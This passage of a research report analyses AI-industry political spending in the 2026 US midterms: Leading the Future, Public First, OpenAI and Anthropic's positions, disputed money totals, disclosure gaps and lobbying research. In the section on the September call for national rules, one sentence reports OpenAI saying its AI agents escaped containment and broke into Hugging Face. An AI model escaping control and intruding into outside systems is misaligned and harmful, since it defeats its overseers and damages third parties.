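Build American AI's campaign began with left-leaning women who post about family life. One of them told her 412,000 Instagram followers that "it's important we invest in American AI". She and another influencer labelled their posts as advertisements but did not say who was paying. A briefing document shows that the group then wanted to recruit left-leaning political commentators, business leaders and men who post about their lifestyle. It also has one known post through Urban Legend, a firm that works with right-wing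 influencers, so it appears to have looked for messengers on both sides of politics.

Voters could not easily have traced any of this because the disclosure rules for online video and 501(c)(4) donors have gaps. Leading the Future's filings do show that it had given Build American AI $500,000 by the end of 2025.

### Election advertisements that left out AI

Koltai's study for Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group, covers more than 300 online video campaigns for or against candidates in the 2026 midterms. She took her examples from Google's public archive of political advertisements, with searches running from 1 January to 23 October, and used FEC filings to trace their funding. She found that both networks' advertisements often did not mention AI and that each network praised or criticised Trump depending on which voters it wanted to reach.

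Leading the Future's Democratic committee told Utah voters that Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while its Republican committee called Chris Gober of Texas a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees did the same in Texas, where they supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred. The study counted campaigns regardless of their cost, so it shows how widespread the practice was but not how much money went into it.

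The Los Angeles Times found the same pattern in both networks' advertising. Public First spent more than $950,000 supporting Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah. One advertisement quoted Trump's promise that she "will never let you down", while the network told the newspaper that it valued her work on AI regulation. Her opponent, Phil Lyman, suspected a personal motive because Public First's co-founder Chris Stewart had held the seat before her.

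The Manhattan primary was the main exception. Public First's advertisements there said that Bores, as a computer engineer, "saw how dangerous unregulated AI could be" and had written the RAISE Act in response. Leading the Future had already made the race about AI money, so Public First risked little by discussing AI.

Leading the Future had reason to avoid AI in its advertisements, because praising a candidate for resisting AI rules would have annoyed many voters in either party's primary. In September 2025 Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly. Two months later the Pew Research Center found that almost equal shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites both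 polls.

The Gallup question does not measure how people would weigh safety against a specific loss, such as a Chinese lead in military AI. A question that named such a loss might have produced a smaller majority, which is one reason for the industry to keep talking about China.

Public First had public opinion on its side, so it must have had a different reason. AI still ranked low among voters' priorities, so voters who agree with a candidate about AI may still choose someone else because of prices, health care or Trump. A network that mainly wants a friendly member of Congress doesn't need to persuade anyone about AI. It needs its candidate to win and to know who helped. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress described the lesson the crypto industry had learned as "there’s no substitute for building up political power".

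The companies that make the advertisements can be hard to identify. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that Leading the Future's two party committees, Think Big and American Mission, were improperly hiding which firms they paid. It alleged that each committee had sent more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware corporations, over $10 million in total that year. The corporations had registered on the same day in 2025 and gave mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

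## How the technology industry split

The companies and investors behind these campaigns were divided, and some changed position between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic disagreed with the other large AI developers over state safety bills. In 2026 OpenAI's employees turned against Leading the Future, a super PAC that their president, Greg Brockman, was funding. Brockman and Ron Conway, two of its best-known donors, stopped giving to it that year.

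### SB 1047 and the researchers who signed

In August 2024, OpenAI joined Google and Meta in criticizing SB 1047. In a letter, OpenAI's Jason Kwon argued that Congress, rather than a state, should regulate frontier models because they affect national security. OpenAI has preferred federal rules ever since, though it later changed its position on several state laws.

Anthropic took a middle position. After Wiener accepted several of the company's amendments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain. Rogelberg describes this as tentative support. The letter gave Newsom some political cover to sign the bill but put little pressure on him to do so.

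Elon Musk was less guarded, writing on X on 26 August that the decision was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. It could have covered his own company, xAI. Musk was also suing OpenAI, one of the bill's main opponents, so rivalry may have made his decision easier.

The companies were also divided internally. Some researchers at OpenAI, Google and Meta had signed the statement supporting the bill, but the companies did not change their positions.

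### Anthropic alone in 2025

Anthropic also disagreed with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta over the ten-year moratorium, which those companies' lobbyists supported. Amodei argued against it in *The New York Times* in June 2025, calling it too blunt for a technology that was changing so fast. He proposed a federal transparency standard for frontier developers instead.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. It said it would have preferred a federal law but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on one. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August, asking that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This resembles the exemption that Nathan Calvin of Encode later accused OpenAI of seeking. Google and Meta did not publicly support the bill, and Meta announced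 its California super PAC while the legislature was still considering it.

Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress thinks Anthropic provoked the industry into spending on elections. "Absent anthropic trying to advance those laws," he told Rogelberg, "I don’t think any of this would have happened necessarily." The dates only partly support this. Leading the Future launched eight weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium 99–1, and 13 days before Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium may have annoyed Leading the Future's founders, but the Senate vote gave them a more direct reason to want different politicians.

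### OpenAI and its president's super PAC

On the day Anthropic announced its first $20 million for Public First Action, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, told staff that OpenAI would not make similar donations. He told CNN that the company wanted to keep control of its political spending (Gold, 2026, *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*). Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave as individuals, with $25 million going to Leading the Future and another $25 million to a super PAC that supports Trump.

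Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future and its affiliates, and people in AI policy circles believe he picked Josh Vlasto as one of its two leaders, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Neither OpenAI nor the network denied this when asked. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Lehane had given advice at the start but was not currently involved.

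Employees also objected to OpenAI's own lobbying. In Illinois, the company had supported a bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability. At a tense meeting in May 2026, staff pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with Leading the Future. Within weeks, OpenAI dropped its support for the liability bill and endorsed SB 315, the Illinois law that requires yearly audits. It suggested that SB 315, SB 53 and the RAISE Act could set the standard for a federal law, an approach Lehane called "reverse federalism".

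*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal messages, reports that Kwon previewed a public statement to employees on 1 June. In the statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that it had given nothing to super PACs or candidates, that Brockman's gift was personal, and that no outside political group spoke for the company. It also criticised "astroturfing", or disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous public one. Days later Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors was behind several anonymous X accounts that used false identities.

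Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the statement and said he disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. His colleague Shantanu Jain pointed out that staff could now show it to congressional aides. But Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had told Transformer on 3 May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. He later said "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that it had never received money from OpenAI and that its two strategists made every decision.

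The federal filings support the denial about money, since they list the Brockmans and not the company. Leamer may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president. His remark that funders have a say is harder to reconcile with the network's reply, and filings cannot show whether they do.

Leading the Future's public positions also moved closer to OpenAI's. In 2025 it and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption. In 2026 Build American AI endorsed SB 315 and Leading the Future endorsed the amended RAISE Act, while the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, opposed both. OpenAI may have influenced the change, but Leading the Future and Build American AI gave up little by doing so, because Illinois's legislature had already passed SB 315 and New York's law had already been enacted.

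### The second $25 million

Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would give $50 million in total. In February it told *The New York Times* that the second half would arrive by the end of March, but the money did not come, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). In June Brockman wrote to staff that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He said he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". The message was not public until the newspaper reported it on 30 September.

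A Bloomberg article on NDTV Profit places the withdrawal after the Bores race and attributes it to "massive pushback" from employees. The pushback is well documented, but the withdrawal came before the vote. Brockman sent his message around 11 June, ten days after OpenAI's statement, and Manhattan voted on 23 June. Guardrails Alliance said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI caused the reversal, but the group launched on 18 June, about a week after the message, so it can't claim much of the credit.

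The second gift was overdue by the end of March, before the May meeting with Lehane, so Brockman may already have been hesitating, perhaps because of earlier complaints that never became public. He also said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. Staff pressure is still the best explanation for why he abandoned the gift, because it is the reason he gave employees.

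Employees went on to fund the other side. Seven current OpenAI employees and one former one gave to Guardrails Alliance, according to Omni's *Anställda på Open AI gav pengar till motståndsgrupp*, a Swedish summary of a WIRED report. The largest gift, $200,000, came from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who works on reducing AI's possible harms to society. He feared that this research would be wasted unless it led to rules that hold companies responsible. Another super PAC, Dream NYC, spent more than $1.7 million supporting Bores. Its two largest backers both work on safety, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, the Los Angeles Times found. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) describes this as a schism within OpenAI.

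### The September call for national rules

In July OpenAI said that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. *Corporate mercenary is a bipartisan profession* (Legum and Crosby, 2026) reports that Amodei published an essay that month calling for regulation of all American frontier companies, and that Altman and Musk endorsed it. Trump rejected the idea immediately. Brockman later signed Trump's voluntary safety agreement on OpenAI's behalf. The agreement provides for independent auditors.

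Leading the Future was still using the Brockmans' first gift, which made up about 31% of the money its committees had publicly raised. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported in October that the network was trying to influence at least 48 congressional races and opposed rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance accused industry leaders of paying "lip service to regulation because they realize where public opinion is".

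OpenAI's call for national rules is weak evidence of its intentions, because a company can safely ask for such rules if it expects Congress to pass none. Its support for SB 315 is stronger evidence, because that law imposes audits on OpenAI itself. Brockman's position is less clear. He wrote in 2025 that being "pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation", but he never publicly asked Leading the Future to stop helping candidates who disagreed.

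### Conway's break

Conway had supplied less than 1% of Leading the Future's publicly reported money, but he mattered more as its only named Democratic funder. In October 2026 Jay Carney, a partner at Conway's investment firm, SV Angel, said Conway regretted ever donating. A spokesperson then said Conway would not donate again.

Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, blame the network for repeating Fairshake's mistake of courting donors from both parties and then alienating some of them with partisan moves. Conway's quarrel with Fairshake over Sherrod Brown fits this account. But his donation to Leading the Future a year later weakens it, because Vlasto worked for both groups at the time and the network had said openly that it would support politicians from either party.

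The political climate had changed more than the network had. Republicans looked likely to lose Congress, and by mid-September Carney, formerly President Obama's press secretary and then Amazon's head of corporate affairs, had taken on the job of repairing the industry's ties with Democrats. Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, was urging Democrats to refuse AI billionaires' money. He wanted the super PAC to become "as toxic as AIPAC", the pro-Israel lobby, according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. Conway started his own effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats, which would have been awkward for a donor to Leading the Future.

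### Interest, belief and reputation

Business interest explains much of the split. A large laboratory can bear compliance costs more easily than a start-up or an open-model developer, and a law that also binds its rivals stops them from gaining an advantage by skipping the same work. Anthropic, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all took positions that fit their business interests. In his September essay, Amodei also acknowledged that regulation would let developers coordinate without breaking antitrust law. A laboratory that delays a model on its own may lose customers to a faster rival, and a private agreement among competitors to delay together could be illegal.

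The account does not explain why OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Both kept their most capable models closed and could have borne the bill's costs at least as easily as Anthropic. It also does not easily explain why OpenAI went from supporting a liability shield in Illinois to endorsing mandatory audits there within weeks, while its size and costs stayed much the same.

Beliefs about risk are the most natural explanation for why some employees signed in support of SB 1047 or gave money to support Bores, since they were opposing their own leaders. Such beliefs also fit Musk's positions better than his business interests do. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code and sued over Colorado's law on discrimination, which is consistent with fearing catastrophe and disliking most other AI rules.

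A company's belief that AI is dangerous does not predict which laws it will accept. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Fifteen months later, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the most ambitious American bill on catastrophic risk from AI. Altman could have believed in the danger and thought the bill a bad remedy. Anthropic also feared the dangers of AI, but it asked the bill's author, Scott Wiener, to weaken the bill's enforcement.

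Reputation best explains the timing of events in 2026. AI laboratories compete for a small number of researchers, and people can easily switch chatbots. In *Bleeding the Future*, QuitGPT tied its ChatGPT boycott to Leading the Future and claimed, without giving a count, that millions of people had deleted the app. It also wrongly said that "ChatGPT & Palantir" built the super PAC, which individuals and investors funded. The association still damaged OpenAI, as Brockman's message to staff shows.

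Yet OpenAI's researchers had also signed in support of SB 1047 in 2024, and the company ignored them. Two years later they had a specific gift to object to and a rival group to fund, and the public was more hostile to AI. Andreessen Horowitz is harder to explain, because its founders gave another $25 million in February 2026 and did not withdraw when the others did. A venture firm has no chatbot subscribers to lose and depends less on keeping AI researchers, so public anger may have hurt it less.

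### Two groups of AI promoters

The split involved only part of the industry. The Los Angeles Times reported that Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft run ordinary corporate PACs that give to both parties, and that Nvidia had no PAC in early 2026. Some observers also think the two networks have more in common than their fight suggests. The Bloomberg article in NDTV Profit calls both "unabashed promoters of AI largely backed by tech money".

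Good evidence supports this view. Anthropic's announcement of its first gift said that policy should "keep America ahead in the AI race", which is close to Leading the Future's language. The company did not ask Public First Action to seek a halt to more powerful models. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, went much further in October when he called for a ban on superintelligent AI. Voters who agreed with him had little reason to think either network represented them.

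The networks are both enthusiastic about AI, but their dispute over preemption is real. If Leading the Future's 2025 campaign for preemption had succeeded, Illinois might never have been able to require the yearly audits that OpenAI now supports.

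## Counting the money

Journalists and campaign groups have put Leading the Future's money at between $54 million and $140 million, and Public First's at between $13 million and $80 million. Most of these figures measure different things, such as money promised, donated or spent on advertising, and a few count the same money twice. FEC filings settle much of the disagreement, but they cover only part of what either network did.

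### Leading the Future's totals

The network itself gave the highest figure, more than $140 million, in April 2026, Axios reported. After the election, a Bloomberg article on NDTV Profit described the $140 million as "committed", which is probably the better word. The total may have included gifts to Build American AI and the Brockmans' second $25 million, which never arrived. The main committee had received $75.98 million by 14 October, according to Libnanews, a Lebanese news site that summarised the committee's FEC page.

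The $125 million that Koltai and Scripps News both reported the network had received looks like a double count. In its complaint to the FEC, the Campaign Legal Center (2026) listed these donors: $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million from their firm, $25 million from the Brockmans and $100,000 from Perplexity. That adds up to $125.1 million, about $49 million more than the committee had received even by October. The committee's filings record gifts from the firm and attribute half to each founder, so anyone who adds the firm's gifts to the founders' shares counts $50 million twice.

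Spending totals are misleading in a similar way. By 14 October the main committee had paid out $52.16 million but had bought no advertisements for or against candidates. It had given $47 million of that to other committees, including $24.5 million to Think Big, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Those committees bought the advertisements, and Citation Needed had counted $37.3 million in advertising by late November.

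If the main committee passes $1 million of Greg Brockman's gift to Think Big, and Think Big spends it on an advertisement against Alex Bores, the filings show two committees each receiving and paying out $1 million, although the network raised and spent only $1 million. Adding the main committee's $52.2 million of payments to the $37.3 million of advertising gives $89.5 million, about $13 million more than the network had raised.

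A correct income total counts each donation once, when it enters the network from outside. By that method the network had raised about $76.8 million by mid-October: $76 million at the main committee, $0.5 million at Think Big, nearly all from Ron Conway, and $0.25 million from Joe Lonsdale at American Mission. Citation Needed's total of $80.8 million is higher because it credits Think Big with $5.5 million. The FEC's *Independent Expenditure-Only Political Committees (Super PACs)* (2026) also lists $5.5 million in receipts for Think Big in 2025, but $5 million of that came from Leading the Future. Excluding that transfer raises the share of the network's money supplied by Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans from the 93% implied by Citation Needed's total to about 98%.

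A correct spending total excludes the transfers and counts only what the committees paid to outsiders. The $37.3 million covers only advertising for or against federal candidates. Think Big alone had paid out $23.1 million by 14 October but had reported only $18.8 million of such advertising by 1 December. Some of the rest went on running costs. Federal figures also omit American Mission Florida, a state committee that was funded entirely by Leading the Future and supported Byron Donalds for governor.

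Bloomberg's figure of at least $54 million is plausible as a count of all these costs. The main committee and Think Big still held $25.8 million on 14 October, so at most about $51 million had left the network by then. The network then bought advertising for Darline Graham in South Carolina. For that race alone, Bloomberg reported $4.1 million, other reporters $4.8 million, and Citation Needed $5.2 million by late November, as later filings came in.

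Reporters have also overstated the network's gifts to its non-profit arm, Build American AI. NOTUS reported that Leading the Future, the main committee, gave $5 million each to Think Big, American Mission and Build American AI in 2025. But the committee's filing shows total payments of $11.04 million that year, which leaves at most $1.04 million for Build American AI after the other two gifts.

### Public First's totals

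Public First's accounts are harder to reconcile because most of its super PACs' money first appears as a gift from its own 501(c)(4) organisation, Public First Action. Citation Needed's *Public First* put the super PACs' income at $12.9 million in October but their spending at $23.3 million. The income figure leaves out most of Public First Action's gifts. Leaving out a transfer makes sense when the money was already counted as income to the committee that sent it. But Public First Action does not report its income to the FEC, so leaving out its gifts drops the money from the total entirely.

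Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) shows receipts of $20.74 million by 30 September, its *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) shows $8.41 million, and its *Public First* (2026) shows $4.91 million. Subtracting the $4.35 million that the Public First super PAC passed to the other two leaves about $29.7 million. At least $24.3 million of that (82%) came from Public First Action. Anthropic's gifts may not be used for election work, so the donors behind that money are unknown.

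| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Its own claim of money raised | More than $140 million (April) | More than $80 million (June) |
| Outside money received by its federal super PACs | $76.8 million (mid-October) | $29.7 million (30 September) |
| Part of that from donors the public cannot identify | Almost none | At least $24.3 million |
| Advertising for or against federal candidates | $37.3 million (late November) | $26.4 million (1 December) |
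| Wider spending total | At least $54 million (Bloomberg) | More than $63 million (its own figure) |

The last two figures in Public First's column, $26.4 million and $63 million, are almost $37 million apart. Some of the difference may be money for issue advertising, state races or outside committees, such as the $3 million for a committee supporting Scott Wiener. No public record breaks down the $63 million, so it is weaker evidence than the $26.4 million.

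The advertising row is the fairest comparison between the networks. Leading the Future spent about 40% more than Public First on advertising, but Public First is ahead in the wider totals.

### Four totals for the Bores race

Reporters have published at least four totals for AI money in the Democratic primary that Bores lost on 23 June.

| Total | What it includes | Date of the count |
|---|---|---|
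| More than $15 million | Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic | Published 22 June, the day before the vote |
| $21.3 million | The two networks: nearly $13.2 million for Bores and $8.2 million against | After the primary; published 29 October |
| $23.2 million | The same two committees: $15.03 million for Bores and $8.16 million against | 1 December |
| About $27 million | Probably other pro-Bores committees as well | Published 26 June |

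The lowest total comes from an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026). It was out of date almost immediately because committees report their last advertisements in the final days before the vote and after it. Sledge's total of $21.3 million covers the complete primary.

The $23.2 million is harder to explain, since it comes from Transformer's tracker and covers the same two committees. The trackers agree on Think Big but differ by about $1.8 million on Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC. Bloomberg's $15 million matches Transformer's figure. According to *About This Tracker*, Transformer uses both the 24-hour reports and the committees' regular reports, and amended filings replace earlier ones. It does not explain how it matches advertisements that appear in both kinds of report. If it fails to match some, its total could be too high, but Citation Needed could equally have missed some filings.

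Rogelberg's article in Fortune (2026) gave the highest total for the race, $27 million. Chris Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, spent nearly $2 million supporting Bores, according to Michigan Public, and Dream NYC spent more than $1.7 million. Adding these amounts to Transformer's figure gives about $26.9 million, so Rogelberg's total probably includes them. Leading the Future spent a similar amount, $27.4 million, but across all its primaries nationwide rather than on this race alone.

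None of the four totals includes the $10 million that a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent on Micah Lasher, the winner. That spending doesn't belong in a count of AI money, but including it brings the total outside money Bores faced or received to between $31 million and $37 million.

### What the public records miss

FEC filings give the best view of spending in federal elections, but a payment can appear in them months after it was made. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on 21 August, lists $315,803 of mail and television advertising for Daniel Koh, a House candidate in Massachusetts, that the committee paid for on 27 February. A count of payments up to June would include this money, but a count of reports filed by June would not. The FEC's summary pages for each committee also exclude the 24- and 48-hour reports, so they lag behind the advertising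 during a campaign.

Spending on state candidates appears in state databases, each with its own rules, so the federal totals omit most of Meta's $65 million.

The largest gap in the data is who donates to 501(c)(4) organisations. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that groups that do not disclose their donors spent at least $1.9 billion on federal races in 2024, nearly double the 2020 record. That figure excludes many kinds of online spending.

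Federal lobbying reports do not divide an organisation's quarterly total by subject. A company's total may cover taxes, trade and government contracts as well as AI safety, so comparing OpenAI's total with Anthropic's would not show which company spent more on lobbying over frontier AI rules. Because safety groups work on fewer subjects, their totals may better reflect what they spent on AI.

California's reports have the same weakness, so the $200,000 figure for Anthropic's spending on SB 53 is uncertain, and at most about $1 million of the record $10.7 million Google spent in one quarter of 2024 can be attributed to SB 1047. In New York, the American Innovators Network's lobbying contracts, worth more than $250,000, cover only the firms' fees, not the full cost of the campaign against the RAISE Act.

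These sums are small beside the election spending. In its record quarter, Google spent about half as much on lobbying in California as the two networks spent on the Bores primary. But lobbyists' influence depends heavily on access, and a few meetings with a governor's staff can cost far less than a week of television advertising.

The lobbying budgets in the EU Transparency Register likewise cover all subjects together. They leave out lobbying of national governments, which is how Mistral and Aleph Alpha did much of their work on the AI Act.

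Google's and Meta's advertising archives include issue advertising that does not appear in FEC filings. They identify the advertiser and keep a copy of each advertisement. But the archives often give spending as a range, and each covers only its own company's platforms. They miss television, mail, text messages and direct payments to influencers.

### Two new companies in Delaware

The FEC complaint concerns payments by Leading the Future's two main advertising committees. A political committee must report the name of anyone it pays more than $200 in a year. By the end of April, 96.8% of Think Big's spending had gone to Lantern Production Consultants LLC, and 94.4% of American Mission's had gone to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Sledge later said that more than $30 million had gone through the new companies, about three times the sum in the complaint. That is plausible, since the two committees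 had reported $34.8 million of advertising by late November and, up to the time of the centre's complaint, had bought all their advertising through these companies.

The complaint depends on whether the companies are genuine suppliers. In a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, the FEC allowed a committee to name only its media firm and not the firm's subcontractors, because the firm was separate from the campaign, negotiated at arm's length and expected to have other clients. The Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge fail this test. Neither has a website, and their only known clients are committees in Leading the Future's network. Think Big reported paying Lantern for polling, research, television advertising, direct mail and text messages, services that usually come from separate specialised firms.

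The FEC has acted in similar cases. In 2017 it settled with Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign, which had routed payments to an Iowa state senator through one of its suppliers. But in 2022 three commissioners voted to dismiss a complaint against another committee, arguing that the duty applies only when the first recipient is merely a conduit. That reading makes the Campaign Legal Center's case harder, because the public record does not show whether Lantern and Summit Ridge have staff who do any of the work themselves.

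The complaint concerns missing information about who made the advertisements. It does not allege that the committees hid donors or misreported how much they spent. Election regulators and journalists use suppliers' names to look for illegal coordination, for example when a candidate and a super PAC hire the same firm. In *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, the Campaign Legal Center suggests a less serious motive for omitting these names, which is that consultants may not want clients in one party to know they also work for a network that supports the other.

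### Beside Fairshake and Elon Musk

The AI networks were among the largest single-issue groups in the 2026 elections, but others spent far more. Bloomberg put Fairshake's spending at $166 million and Elon Musk's at more than $445 million, about three and eight times its figure for Leading the Future.

Corporate spending on elections is rising. In *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge*, the watchdog Public Citizen counted $517 million of corporate money in the 2026 cycle so far, nearly a third of everything companies had reported since the *Citizens United* ruling in 2010. Crypto, AI, Big Tech and online betting companies supplied $294 million (57%) of the $517 million.

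The size of the industry side's lead in fundraising depends on whether Public First's own claims count. After the second-quarter filings, Axios judged that safety groups were "far behind industry fundraising", but the filings covered only the super PACs. If Public First Action's claim of more than $80 million is right and excludes Anthropic's second $20 million, the group had raised more by late July than Leading the Future's committees have reported to the FEC. Meta's $65 million would still put the industry side ahead, with a total of about $142 million, not counting any money Build American AI raised for itself.

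## Did the spending decide what became law?

Donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, and lobbyists spend most on the hardest fights, so simply comparing money with results can make spending look more or less powerful than it is. Political scientists who have tried to correct for this have found stronger evidence that money buys attention than that it buys laws. The record on AI rules mostly fits their findings.

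### Research on lobbying, access and persuasion

The largest study of American lobbying, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) by Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists, followed 98 policy issues for four years. To avoid studying only famous fights, the researchers picked organisations at random from the federal lobbying register, giving more weight to the most active, and asked each one which issue it had worked on most recently. About 60% of the campaigns changed nothing. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

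*Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), an earlier paper from the same project, compared the opposing sides on each issue. The side with the most resources won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on the resource measured, such as campaign gifts or lobbying budgets, which is close to chance. The paper's explanations are that well-funded campaigns provoke their opponents to organise, and that rich and poor groups often work on the same side, so wealth does not separate winners from losers. Even a rich and popular side can fail. Telephone companies and consumer groups tried to abolish a federal tax on phone bills. They faced no organised opposition and only two House members voted against repeal, but the Senate ran out of time.

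Existing policy had the advantage, and government officials mattered more than lobbyists. The researchers estimated that a proposed change had a 24% chance of succeeding within two years in a typical case, but only 6% if the president's administration opposed it.

These results are a limited guide to AI. The interviews took place around 2000, a decade before super PACs existed. Existing law may also reflect battles that wealthy groups won long ago, in which case an even record on new proposals does not mean equal influence. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues return to the same 98 issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* to ask whether business groups have since gained ground.

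The best evidence on access comes from an experiment in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2015). A liberal campaign group asked 191 members of Congress for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. Everyone who would attend had given to political campaigns, but the group described them as "local campaign donors" to a randomly chosen third of the offices and as "local constituents" to the rest. Eight of the 64 offices that heard about donors (12.5%) offered a meeting with the member or the chief of staff, compared with three of the other 127 (2.4%). Because the offices were chosen at random, shared opinions between donors and members cannot explain the gap.

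The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed anything. Only nine members went on to co-sponsor the bill, in equal proportions in the two groups. Kalla and Broockman wrote in *How Campaign Money Facilitates Access to Policymakers* (2015) that they did not know whether this kind of access leads to influence. *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, by Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, tested how cities in five states handled freedom-of-information requests and found no sign that donors had better access. But cities have a legal duty to answer such requests, while members of Congress can refuse a meeting. These findings probably apply less to AI than they seem to, because a large developer can get a meeting without a donation. Mistral, for example, reached ministers and the French president within months of its founding.

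*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) models lobbying as help for legislators who already share the lobbyist's aims. The lobbyist supplies research, political intelligence and staff work, so the legislator gets more done. The theory describes much of the AI campaign well. CCIA's $600 billion estimate gave supporters of preemption a number to quote. On the other side, foundation-funded fellows gave congressional offices free expertise, and Encode helped draft SB 53. If the theory is right, money mainly affects how hard politicians work on a subject, and counting converted votes would miss the effect.

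Election advertising persuades fewer voters than its cost suggests. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments and added nine of their own. The average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero in both sets. They found persuasion in two rare situations. In one, a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the other side invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. In the other, a campaign contacted voters long before election day, but the effect faded. These findings cover only general elections. Advertising has more room to work in primaries, where the candidates belong to the same party and voters may know little about them. Leading the Future gave a similar reason for spending most of its money on primaries.

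The most comparable research is on crypto money. In *Move Fast and Break Everything*, Ferguson, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how House Democrats voted in 2025 on the industry's two bills, the GENIUS Act and the Clarity Act. Each additional $1,000 a member received from crypto interests was associated with 0.2% higher odds of voting for the GENIUS Act. At that rate, an additional $100,000 corresponds to about 22% higher odds, or a chance of voting yes of about 55% instead of 50%. Conservative Democrats and those from wealthy districts were also more likely to vote yes, while a district's presidential vote made no difference.

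Crypto donors may have been good at spotting Democrats who were already friendly to them. Three of the researchers addressed that objection in an earlier study of Democrats who voted for the Dodd-Frank financial reforms and later voted on weakening them. An additional $100,000 in donations was associated with 13.9% higher odds of a vote to weaken the law. That design holds the member's original position constant, but it cannot rule out that some members changed their minds for other reasons and donors then rewarded them.

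### Eight outcomes and their rival explanations

Spending decided an outcome only if the outcome would have been different without it. The AI super PACs could not have decided several outcomes, because Leading the Future and Meta's first committee did not launch until August 2025. By then Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, the Senate had rejected the moratorium and the EU had published its Code of Practice. The industry's money could only have influenced those outcomes through lobbying, advertising and research.

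| Case | Outcome | Industry effort | Rival explanations | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Newsom vetoed it | Open letters, petitions, a lobbyist close to Newsom | Newsom's own objections; pressure from Democrats in Congress | Lobbying probably contributed; the part money played is unknown |
| SB 53, California | Became law with smaller fines and no outside audits | Lobbying in the last weeks before the vote | Wiener needed Newsom's signature after the 2024 veto | Lobbying probably weakened the text but did not stop the law |
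| RAISE Act, New York | Became law after Hochul replaced most of the text | Lobbying contracts, advertising, requests for a veto | Hochul wanted to match California | Lobbying very probably weakened the text |
| Ten-year moratorium | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 | Lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta | Governors, attorneys general and child-safety groups opposed it | The effort failed |
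| HB 286, Utah | Died in the state Senate | None reported | The White House opposed it | White House pressure is a better explanation than money |
| SB 5, Connecticut | Became law | CCIA testified and asked for a veto | The governor wanted a law | The request failed; any effect on the wording is unknown |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Binding duties survived; the Code of Practice lost some measures | Position papers, access to ministers, private workshops | Governments wanted AI industries of their own; the new Commission was cutting rules | Lobbying probably changed details but did not remove the duties |
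| Bores primary, New York | Bores lost | About $8 million against him | Lasher's endorsements; $10 million from a group backed by Michael Bloomberg | Unproven |

The main evidence on whether industry spending led Newsom to veto SB 1047 is his later decision to sign SB 53, which covers much the same companies but imposes lighter requirements. The industry had wanted a lighter burden, but Newsom had reason to worry about that burden even without lobbying, because so many leading AI companies are in California.

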